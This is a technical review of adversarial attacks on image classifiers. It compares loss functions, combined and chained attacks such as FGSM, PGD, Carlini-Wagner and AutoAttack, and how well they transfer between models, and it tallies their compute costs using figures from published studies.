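The constant δ is tiny and only matters for ties. Suppose the target's logit is 2 and the other logits are 5, 4 and 1. The margin loss is 3, and its gradient lowers only the logit at 5. The minimal-difference loss is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and its gradient lowers the logits at 5 and 4 but not the one at 1, which is already below the target. Cross-entropy also lowers several logits at once, but it gives most weight to the highest and some even to those already below the target.

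APGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average with this loss than with the others, depending on the dataset and model. Lin and colleagues used a random target for each image and gave every attack 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, they repeated each test from 20 random starts.

They then built an attack called constrained gradient descent (CGD), which borrows from FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It starts with a step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. Later steps use the Adam optimiser, as Carlini-Wagner does, on a weighted sum of the minimal-difference loss and a penalty for exceeding the budget. At each step, the attack rounds and clips a copy of the image to the budget and checks whether the classifier assigns that copy to the target class.

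CGD found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than APGD with the minimal-difference loss, and took 11% to 19% less time than the APGD attacks. Some of the extra successes may come from tuning, because Lin and colleagues tuned CGD for each model but ran APGD with its default settings.

### Better loss or more attacks?

Lin and colleagues report relative percentages, so 10% more means 110 successes instead of 100. Their results should therefore be compared with the searched chains' relative gains of 1.6% to 3.9%, not with the gains in percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the minimal-difference loss found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples than the best of the three older losses. That range is about the same as the searched chains' range, although the budgets differ.

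The evidence for the new loss is still stronger, since it needed no extra steps and was compared with the best of three losses, while the chains were compared only with PGD. It also helped more on ImageNet, where CGD found 11.0% more examples than APGD with the margin loss at 4/255 and 13.6% more at 8/255. CGD's advantage over the minimal-difference loss was never more than about 1.3% on average, so most of that gain must come from the loss. With 1,000 classes, many other classes can score above the target at once, which is when the margin loss should do worst. Mao and colleagues didn't test targeted chains on ImageNet.

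Neither study tried a targeted union of cross-entropy and the margin loss. They also didn't try switching from one loss to the other partway through a targeted attack, though this helped untargeted attacks in tests by Antoniou and colleagues. A union would probably succeed on some additional images, because Lin and colleagues found that every attack they ran, including CGD, succeeded on some images where all the others failed. But a single attack also broke a slightly different set of images from each random start, so extra restarts with the minimal-difference loss might help as much.

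## Do combined attacks transfer to other models?

Images made with a good chain or union of attacks fool other models slightly more often than images made with the best single attack. In tests by Mao and colleagues, chains found by search left a second model's accuracy 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points lower. Adding momentum to a single attack, or using several models at once to make the images, has raised success rates by far more, though on different models and data.

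In work on combined attacks, "transfer" can refer to reusing images or reusing recipes. An attacker who can't compute the target model's gradients can make adversarial images on another model, the source, and hope they also fool the target. An attacker who has the target's gradients can instead take a recipe, which is a list of attacks and settings found on the source, and use it to make new images on the target. A recipe can therefore work well on many models even if the images it produces rarely fool any model except the one they were made on.

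### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

The four-pixel linear model can serve as the source. Suppose the attacker wants to fool a second model,

s′(x) = 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 0.1

Both models give the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.4 and classify it correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.1, using the source model's gradient, lowers both scores to −0.1, so both models misclassify the altered image.

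The ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 finds a change of length 0.146 instead of 0.2 and stops at the source model's decision boundary. The second model gives that image a score of 0.053 and still classifies it correctly. With κ = 0.1, the attack continues until the source model's score is −0.1. The change is then 0.183 long, and the second model's score is −0.033, so it misclassifies the image. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 is the best of the three attacks at finding a small change, but it leaves no margin for differences between the models.

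Iterative attacks have another weakness on nonlinear models. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow bends in the source model's boundary that other models don't share. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares this to overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data. In this analogy, the attacker trains the image, using the source model as the training data.

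### One step or many?

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They made 1,000 adversarial images on each model with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the range over all 12 pairs of different models.

| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate on all images |
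|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely class | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The transfer rate counts only images that the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. FGSM's average lead over the basic iterative method is about 15 points on this measure, but less than 5 points in the error rate on all images. The transfer rate probably flatters FGSM. It fooled the source less often, and the images on which it succeeded were presumably easier to turn into errors on any model. An attacker who sends every image, without first checking which ones fooled the source, should look at the second column. (Those error rates also include the roughly 22% of clean images that such models get wrong anyway.)

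FGSM's advantage is clearer on a stricter measure. FGSM pushed the correct class out of the second model's top five guesses on 22% to 30% of images, compared with 13% to 19% for the basic iterative method.

Transfer also depends heavily on how much the attack changes the image. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second model rose by more than 20%. A chain without re-projection could therefore transfer better than its parts simply because it changes the image more.

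### Momentum and several source models

Momentum lets an iterative attack keep its strength on the source without losing transfer. The version that Dong and colleagues proposed adds each new gradient to a running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) stops large gradients from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier total the attack keeps. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, which gives every past gradient equal weight.

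They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly, again with ε = 16/255. These are the success rates for images made on Inception v3, with ten steps for both iterative attacks:

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
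| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

FGSM transferred better than its ordinary iterative version in 10 of the 12 pairings of these four models. As Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, transfer gradually fell for the ordinary version but stayed high for the version with momentum.

Part of the difference may come from how far each attack moved the pixels. The step size was ε/10, so a pixel that moved up seven times and down three ended only 0.4ε from its original value, while FGSM moved every pixel by the full ε. Momentum makes successive steps go in the same direction more often, so pixels move further. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation's larger ℓ2 length may help transfer.

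Attacking several models at once helped even more. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three models, attacked the average, and tested the resulting images on the fourth. With Inception v3 held out, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, the ordinary iterative attack on 72.1% and the momentum version on 87.9%. The ordinary iterative attack now beat FGSM on all four held-out models, by 8 to 26 points. This supports the overfitting explanation, because images made to fool three models depend less on the peculiarities of any one.

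*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive update rule to eight momentum-based attacks and reports that the new versions generally transfer better than the originals. It combines techniques within a single update rule, so it doesn't test whether chaining or pooling separate attacks improves transfer.

### How κ changes transfer

Carlini and Wagner suggested raising κ to make adversarial images transfer between models. They tested this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by making images on one MNIST model and trying them on another, each trained on half of the training data. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When defensive distillation protected the second model, reaching that rate took κ = 40.

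In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the test against a distilled model with randomly chosen target classes. The sizes are averages over the images for which the attack succeeded.

| κ | Targeted success rate | Mean ℓ2 length | Mean largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 0.98 |

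Transfer declined beyond κ = 40, probably because the optimiser often couldn't reach such a large margin even on the source model. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same problem.

At κ = 40, the largest pixel change averaged 0.92, about three times the common ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 for MNIST. A fixed-budget attack couldn't make most of these changes, so raising κ would help it less. The iterative FGSM attacks in the same test reached the target class on less than 2% of images, but Chen and colleagues had used the smallest ε that worked on the source model. Those images had hardly any margin either, and a larger ε might have increased it.

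Comparisons of transfer depend on κ, the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence parameter. *TREND* (2020) found that PGD images transferred more readily than Carlini-Wagner images made with κ = 0, and that raising κ improved transfer but made the changes to the images larger.

### All three attacks under one limit

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested FGSM, the basic iterative method and ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner with a large κ of 50. They used about 500 ImageNet images that five classifiers all labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. They let each attack make large changes, then clipped the results to the same ℓ∞ limits. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over all the models, using the source model that worked best for it.

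| ℓ∞ limit | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20/255 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 40/255 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 70/255 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

FGSM and Carlini-Wagner were almost equal throughout the range, and the iterative method was ahead in the middle. The averages include the source model, which may explain some of that lead.

The clipping may also have helped the iterative method. Petrov and Hospedales ran 100 steps of 1/255 and then clipped the total change, so a pixel that moved up 70 times and down 30 was 40/255 above its original value before clipping. Clipping to 20/255 left it at the limit, in the direction it had moved most often. The result resembles an attack with momentum more than an ordinary iterative attack with a budget of 20/255.

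Petrov and Hospedales didn't pool the three attacks, so their results leave open how well a union would transfer.

### Chains and unions across architectures

Mao and colleagues tested whether combined attacks transfer between models. They adversarially trained a ResNet, a VGG network and an Inception network on CIFAR-10, generated adversarial images using one network, and measured another network's accuracy on those images.

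| Source → second model | Best single attack | Union | Searched chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet → VGG | 64.75% | 63.93% | 63.85% |
| ResNet → Inception | 67.34% | 66.05% | 66.21% |
| VGG → ResNet | 67.21% | 65.23% | 64.98% |
| VGG → Inception | 63.42% | 61.33% | 60.81% |
| Inception → ResNet | 65.29% | 64.98% | 64.38% |
| Inception → VGG | 59.82% | 58.54% | 58.32% |

On average, the chain lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than the best single attack did, and the union lowered it by 1.3 points more. The chain beat the union in five of the six pairings, but never by more than 0.6 points. Most of the additional drop therefore came from using several attacks, and chaining them added little.

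Attack images made on a different architecture are still much weaker than white-box attacks. Mao and colleagues report white-box accuracies of 42.2% for a VGG network and 47.7% for an Inception network trained in the same way. If those are the same models, their accuracy was 13 to 22 points higher when the images came from another architecture.

The comparison may also favour the chains. The search scored each candidate by the second model's accuracy, so it needed that model's predictions on thousands of images. An attacker with that much access could use a query-based attack instead. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they chose the single attack and the union the same way as the chains. If they reused those that worked best in white-box tests, the single attack was MultiTargeted, which may not transfer best of the attacks in the pool.

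A union also loses its guarantee if the attacker can send only one version of each image. Suppose attack A's images fool the second model on images 1 to 4, and attack B's fool it on images 3 to 6. Sending both versions of every image fools it on all six. An attacker who has to choose one version of each, using only the source model, could fool it on two to six images, and so might do worse than with either attack alone, which fools it on four. Mao and colleagues pool the outputs of each chain's stages, but don't specify whether they tested the second model on all of them or only one.

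### What does the opening FGSM step do?

All six transfer chains begin with FGSM at an ε of only 2/255 or 3/255. The best three-stage white-box chain on CIFAR-10 didn't include FGSM. Mao and colleagues conclude that the search left out some strong attacks because they transfer poorly, and selected FGSM and PGD with momentum because they transfer well.

The evidence is stronger for momentum than for FGSM. Every chain includes at least one long stage of PGD with momentum at the full 8/255, and four of the six contain only momentum PGD and the FGSM step. The other two add fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner. None includes MultiTargeted, the strongest single attack in the white-box tests.

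The simplest chain for transferring an attack from VGG to ResNet is FGSM at ε = 2/255 followed by 100 steps of PGD with momentum. The first step of a momentum attack also follows the sign of the gradient, so FGSM starts PGD further along a direction it would have taken anyway. At such a small ε, FGSM alone would rarely fool an adversarially trained model.

The FGSM step may still help a little. It adds only one step, so the search's penalty for extra steps is small, and the search might keep it even if it did nothing. But the search could also have left that stage empty. If it had chosen between the two at random with equal odds, the probability of picking FGSM all six times would have been 1 in 64. Running the same chains without their first stage would measure the effect directly, but Mao and colleagues don't report that test.

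They also don't report results for PGD with momentum alone, and the version in their pool probably didn't use the best momentum setting. They set μ to 0.25, so a gradient from two steps back has only a sixteenth of the weight of the current one. Dong and colleagues got their best results with μ at about 1. Their tests used ordinary ImageNet models, so the best setting for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models may differ. Still, a better-tuned momentum attack could plausibly match the chains.

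### Reusing a recipe

A sequence of attacks transfers to other models more reliably than the adversarial images it produces. Mao and colleagues took the sequence they had found on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet and ran it on six other adversarially trained models, using each model's own gradients. They then searched for a new sequence for each model.

| Model or dataset | AutoAttack | Reused chain | Chain from a new search |
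|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 42.41% | 42.22% | 42.13% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.27% | 49.90% | 49.90% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 48.12% | 47.67% | 47.61% |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 56.36% | 55.91% | 55.74% |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 88.61% | 88.32% | 88.24% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.84% | 17.59% | 17.54% |

The reused chain still lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did on every model. A new search lowered it by at most another 0.17 points, and on DenseNet the new search found the same chain.

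All six new searches put MultiTargeted first, but none of the chains chosen to make transferable images used it. Attacking many models with their own gradients evidently calls for a different chain than making images that fool a model whose gradients are unavailable.

Mao and colleagues caution that a chain of attacks may not carry over to a different defence. The six models in the table differ in architecture or data, but all use standard adversarial training. The same chain also did well on the other CIFAR-10 defences they tested, where searching for a new chain gained at most 0.19 points.

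### Reaching one chosen class on another model

Targeted transfer is much harder, because the second model has to assign the input to the specific wrong class the attacker chose. Two models may have very similar boundaries around the correct class but different classes on the other side.

Dong and colleagues attacked the average logits of six ImageNet models and tested the resulting adversarial images on a seventh. They raised the perturbation limit ε to 48/255, three times the limit in their untargeted tests.

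| Attack | Success on the six source models together | Success on a held-out ordinary model | Success on a held-out adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1–0.5% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.1% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6–99.9% | 3.3–9.0% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.5–99.8% | 11.4–17.6% | 0.2–0.9% |

Targeted FGSM attacks don't transfer well, despite FGSM's reputation for transferability. They hardly ever produced the chosen class even on the models used to compute the gradient, so there were almost no successful examples to transfer.

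Chen and colleagues report a far higher figure for Carlini-Wagner, 87.4%, but their test had only ten classes, the two models had the same architecture, and the attack had no perturbation budget. Even in that test, success on the hardest target class never exceeded 30.5%.

The choice of loss function may matter more for whether a targeted attack transfers than for whether it succeeds on the source model. The gradient of targeted cross-entropy is a sum of the directions from the target toward each other class, weighted by that class's probability. Once the target is the source model's top class, the sum mostly reflects the second-ranked class, which may be different on another model. Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed a loss that instead raises the target's logit, Z_t, and so keeps pushing toward the target regardless of which class is second.

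It is harder to say how well targeted combinations of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner transfer. Mao and colleagues tested their targeted chains only on the models whose gradients they used, and Petrov and Hospedales ran all three attacks only in untargeted form. Given the results for FGSM alone, adding it to a targeted union would probably help very little, if at all. A union of momentum PGD and Carlini-Wagner with a large κ would be a more promising test, especially with images made on several source models.

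## What do combined attacks cost to run?

The compute a combined attack needs depends mainly on its most demanding component and on how many images that component runs on. Adding FGSM or PGD takes little extra compute, while adding the original Carlini-Wagner attack can increase the total a hundredfold.

### Counting gradient evaluations

The usual unit of cost is the gradient evaluation, which is one forward and one backward pass through the model for one image.

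| Attack | Evaluations per image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | steps × restarts | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| MultiTargeted | steps × target classes | 100 × 9 = 900 |
| Carlini-Wagner | steps × binary-search rounds | 1,000 × 9 = 9,000 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack takes 200,000 evaluations per image with the 20 rounds of 10,000 steps they used to compare loss functions. The compute needed for a chain of attacks is the sum of what each stage needs. A mixed-loss attack takes about as much compute as PGD with the same number of steps, even when it uses a weighted sum of losses, because one backward pass gives the gradient of the whole sum.

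Some benchmarks count forward and backward passes separately, so one gradient evaluation usually counts as two passes. Square makes only forward passes, though, and Cinà and colleagues found implementations of Carlini-Wagner and FAB that take two backward passes per step because they compute the gradients of two logits separately.

### Passing on only the unbroken images

A union at a fixed budget can skip any image that an earlier attack has broken. Suppose it starts with n₀ images, attack k costs cₖ evaluations per image, and nₖ images remain unbroken after it. The total cost of m attacks is

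C = c₁n₀ + c₂n₁ + … + cₘnₘ₋₁

Here is the calculation for 10,000 images, counting a Carlini-Wagner success only if the change is within the budget:

| Attack | Images attacked | Evaluations | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 6,000 | 240,000 | 5,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 rounds of 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 45,000,000 | – |

Running FGSM and PGD first cuts the total to 45.25 million evaluations, about half the 90 million that Carlini-Wagner would take if it ran on every image. PGD takes 240,000 evaluations and saves 9 million by breaking 1,000 images that Carlini-Wagner would otherwise have to attack. Carlini-Wagner still accounts for over 99% of the total. Replacing it with 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss would reduce the total to 450,000.

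The order of the attacks changes the cost but not the union's accuracy, because an image counts as broken if any attack on the list can break it. For two attacks, let p_A and p_B be the shares of images that each would break if run on all of them. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B per image, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. Running A first is therefore cheaper when

p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

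FGSM breaks 40% of the images with one evaluation per image, so its ratio of success rate to evaluations is 0.4. Even if 40-step PGD broke every image, its ratio would be only 0.025, so FGSM should run first.

This argument holds only if an attack's result on one image doesn't depend on the other attacks or images. Random starts can break this condition if all the attacks share one random-number generator, because skipping an image changes the starting points for later ones. The hybrid attack Variant A+ can break it too. Al-Najjar and Jelasity use one batch of images to choose the step at which Variant A+ switches losses, then reuse that step for all later batches. If an earlier attack removes images from that batch, the chosen step may change.

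Skipping also doesn't work when minimum-norm attacks are combined to plot a full curve of accuracy against ε. A later attack may find a closer adversarial example for an image that an earlier one has broken, so every attack has to run on every image.

### Robust models cost more to test

AutoAttack skips images that an earlier attack has already broken, and the measured number of forward passes fits the formula. On the WideResNet-28-10 that Melis and colleagues tested, 67.8% of images were still unbroken when Square began. Square makes up to 5,000 forward passes per image, so it should have added an average of about 3,390 passes per test image. The measured increase was 3,393.

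A robust model therefore costs more to evaluate than a weak one. Scionis and colleagues report that, under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack's cost ranged from 183 to 6,691 passes per image across 30 defences. If a is the share of images that survive, their figures are close to

200 + 9,600a

The first 200 passes come from the 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy that AutoAttack runs on every image. This approximation is within about 3% of the reported number of passes for every model that AutoAttack didn't break completely.

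### Why the same count can take different times

Software normally attacks images in batches, because a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many at once. Suppose the attack succeeds on 127 images in a batch of 128 at the first step, but runs for all 100 steps on the last one. If the software removes each image once the attack succeeds on it, it makes 227 gradient evaluations. If it keeps the batch together until the last image is finished, it makes 12,800. Early stopping therefore saves much less time in programs that keep the batch together, even when the attack succeeds quickly on most images.

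Cinà and colleagues timed two nearly identical attacks on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method from the library Foolbox and PGD from AdvLib. Both made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but Foolbox took 692 seconds and AdvLib took 282. With one image per batch, they took almost the same time, 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The gap with larger batches probably comes from the search for the smallest ε that works on each image, since AdvLib was the only library tested that could use a different ε for each image in a batch.

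Attacks also take longer on larger models. On an H100 GPU, Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran 100 steps of APGD in 272 seconds on a WideResNet-28-10 and 1,370 seconds on the larger WideResNet-70-16. Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR changed these times by less than 2%. Published times are therefore most useful for comparing attacks on the same model, machine and software.

### What the searched chain's 800 leaves out

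Mao and colleagues report 1,000 gradient evaluations per image for PGD (100 steps with 10 restarts), 4,850 for AutoAttack and 800 for the chain of attacks they found by search. The chain runs 75 steps of MultiTargeted against each of nine classes, then 125 steps of fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner, for a total of 9 × 75 + 125 = 800. They describe their method as six times faster than AutoAttack, which matches the ratio of 4,850 to 800.

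These figures are for computation per image, before skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken, so the actual ratio depends on how many images each stage breaks. The AutoAttack figure also can't include all of Square's forward passes, since Square alone can make 5,000.

The 800 evaluations per image also exclude the search that found the chain, which took three GPU-days. The search tried roughly 420 chains, each on 4,000 images. If the chains averaged 800 evaluations per image, the search used about 1.34 billion evaluations, about as many as 28 AutoAttack runs would use on a test set of 10,000 images.

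Reusing the chain can make up for the evaluations used in the search. Each time the chain replaces AutoAttack on 10,000 images, it saves 4,050 evaluations per image, or 40.5 million in total, so the savings exceed the search's evaluations at the 34th model. If the average candidate took only 400 evaluations, this would happen at the 17th. Skipping broken images would reduce the saving per model, so it would take more models to reach that point in both cases.

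A new search for every model would never save as much computation as it used, and new searches lowered accuracy only slightly more than reusing the chain did.

The chain saves far fewer evaluations when compared with MultiTargeted alone, which takes 900. It would have to be run on more than 1,300 models to save as much computation as the search used, so the reason to prefer it to MultiTargeted has to be that it lowers accuracy further.

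### Times for G-PGA and other alternatives

Naseer and colleagues say that G-PGA, an attack guided by a second model, takes 85% less time on CIFAR-100 than the faster of two versions of AutoAttack. G-PGA took 88 minutes on a V100 GPU, compared with 581 for the faster AutoAttack and 2,598 for the full version. On CIFAR-10, the times were 87, 149 and 683 minutes, so G-PGA took only 41% less time than the faster version.

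G-PGA runs both models at every step, so 50 steps take about as much compute as 100 steps of PGD if the models are the same size. An evaluator who doesn't already have a suitable second model must also train one.

Another single attack, BETA, also saves time. It maximises the margin toward each wrong class in turn, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that it was 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average. AutoAttack's estimate of robustness was no better.

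Some evaluators run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images. The last two changes alone reduce the computation for the APGD stages to about a tenth. Its accuracies were roughly 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 67%, the standard error is 0.9 points, so a difference of that size on a single model could come from the choice of images.

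### Accuracy gained per minute

Melis and colleagues report timings for 1,000 images, which show how much each part of AutoAttack adds for the time it takes. APGD with cross-entropy, the starting point, took 74 seconds on the ordinary robust model and 22 seconds on the one that masks its gradients.

| Attack added | Ordinary model: extra time | Extra images broken | Masked model: extra time | Extra images broken |
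|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 482 s | 36 | 171 s | 113 |
| Targeted FAB | 702 s | 0 | 166 s | 0 |
| Square | 1,191 s | 0 | 313 s | 109 |

On the ordinary model, targeted APGD broke 4.5 additional images per minute, and the attacks run in the remaining 32 minutes broke none. On the masked model, Square broke about 21 additional images per minute. An evaluator can't always tell beforehand whether a model is masked, so checking for masking means spending time on Square even when the model turns out to be ordinary.

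Targeted APGD looks less worth its running time when compared with a better untargeted attack. On the WideResNet-28-10 that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, Variant A+ took 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds and lowered accuracy by a further 0.15 percentage points. Running both as a union took 2,080 seconds and lowered accuracy by another 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000.

### Would more steps or restarts do as well?

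A fair test compares a combination with a single attack given the same total computation. In the 10,000-image example, the Carlini-Wagner stage uses 9,000 evaluations on each surviving image. That is enough for 225 more restarts of 40-step PGD, so a combination that includes Carlini-Wagner should have to beat PGD with those extra restarts.

Extra steps help most when the attack hasn't converged. Naseer and colleagues ran PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps, using cross-entropy and then the margin loss:

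| Defence and dataset | Cross-entropy: 10 / 20 / 100 steps | Margin loss: 10 / 20 / 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% / 47.5% / 46.8% | 47.8% / 46.4% / 45.8% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 54.3% / 53.4% / 53.1% | 52.6% / 52.1% / 52.0% |
| Feature Scattering, SVHN | 60.6% / 46.1% / 25.7% | 53.4% / 37.7% / 19.3% |

On TRADES, 10 steps with the margin loss lowered accuracy further than 100 steps with cross-entropy, which took ten times the computation. On Feature Scattering, going from 20 to 100 steps with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by about 20 points, compared with only 8 points from changing the loss at 20 steps. Anyone who tested a combination on that model with too few steps could easily credit the combination with a gain that came from the extra steps.

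Combining attacks can still help when the total number of steps is equal. Antoniou and colleagues found this both for a union of two losses and for switching between them. The union that Mao and colleagues found used 800 evaluations, compared with 900 for MultiTargeted alone, and lowered accuracy more on all seven CIFAR-10 defences.

Neither comparison includes many restarts of one attack with the same total compute. Scionis and colleagues address the choice between restarts and new attacks more directly, by building unions of minimum-norm attacks under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. At each stage, their program selects the new attack, restart or longer run that most reduces the gap between the union and the best result of the whole pool, per added pass.

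Under the ℓ∞ norm, the program used the first 4,000 passes for a fast minimum-norm attack and for minimum-norm versions of APGD with two losses, including some restarts. It used 3,800 of the next 4,000 for more restarts of the two APGD versions, and 3,500 of the last 4,000 for a new attack and its restarts. After the first few attacks, more restarts were therefore a better use of passes than a new attack for a while, but adding a new attack later became the better use.

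Tripling the limit from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised the union's average score on 13 new models only slightly, from 99.29% to 99.57% of the best score possible with the pool.

The 4,000-pass union also did nearly as well as AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. AutoAttack used more than 4,000 passes on ten of the new models (between 5,074 and 6,691), and on those the union left accuracy only 0.16 points higher on average. Under the ℓ2 norm, the union matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 new models, though AutoAttack used far fewer passes on some of them.

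The limits don't include the passes used to design the unions. To choose the attacks, Scionis and colleagues ran the whole pool on 1,000 images for each of 17 other models. For the ℓ∞ norm alone, that could take about a billion passes if every run used its full allowance. As with the searched chain, the number of passes per image is low only if the result is reused, but the released unions can be run on a new model without repeating the search.
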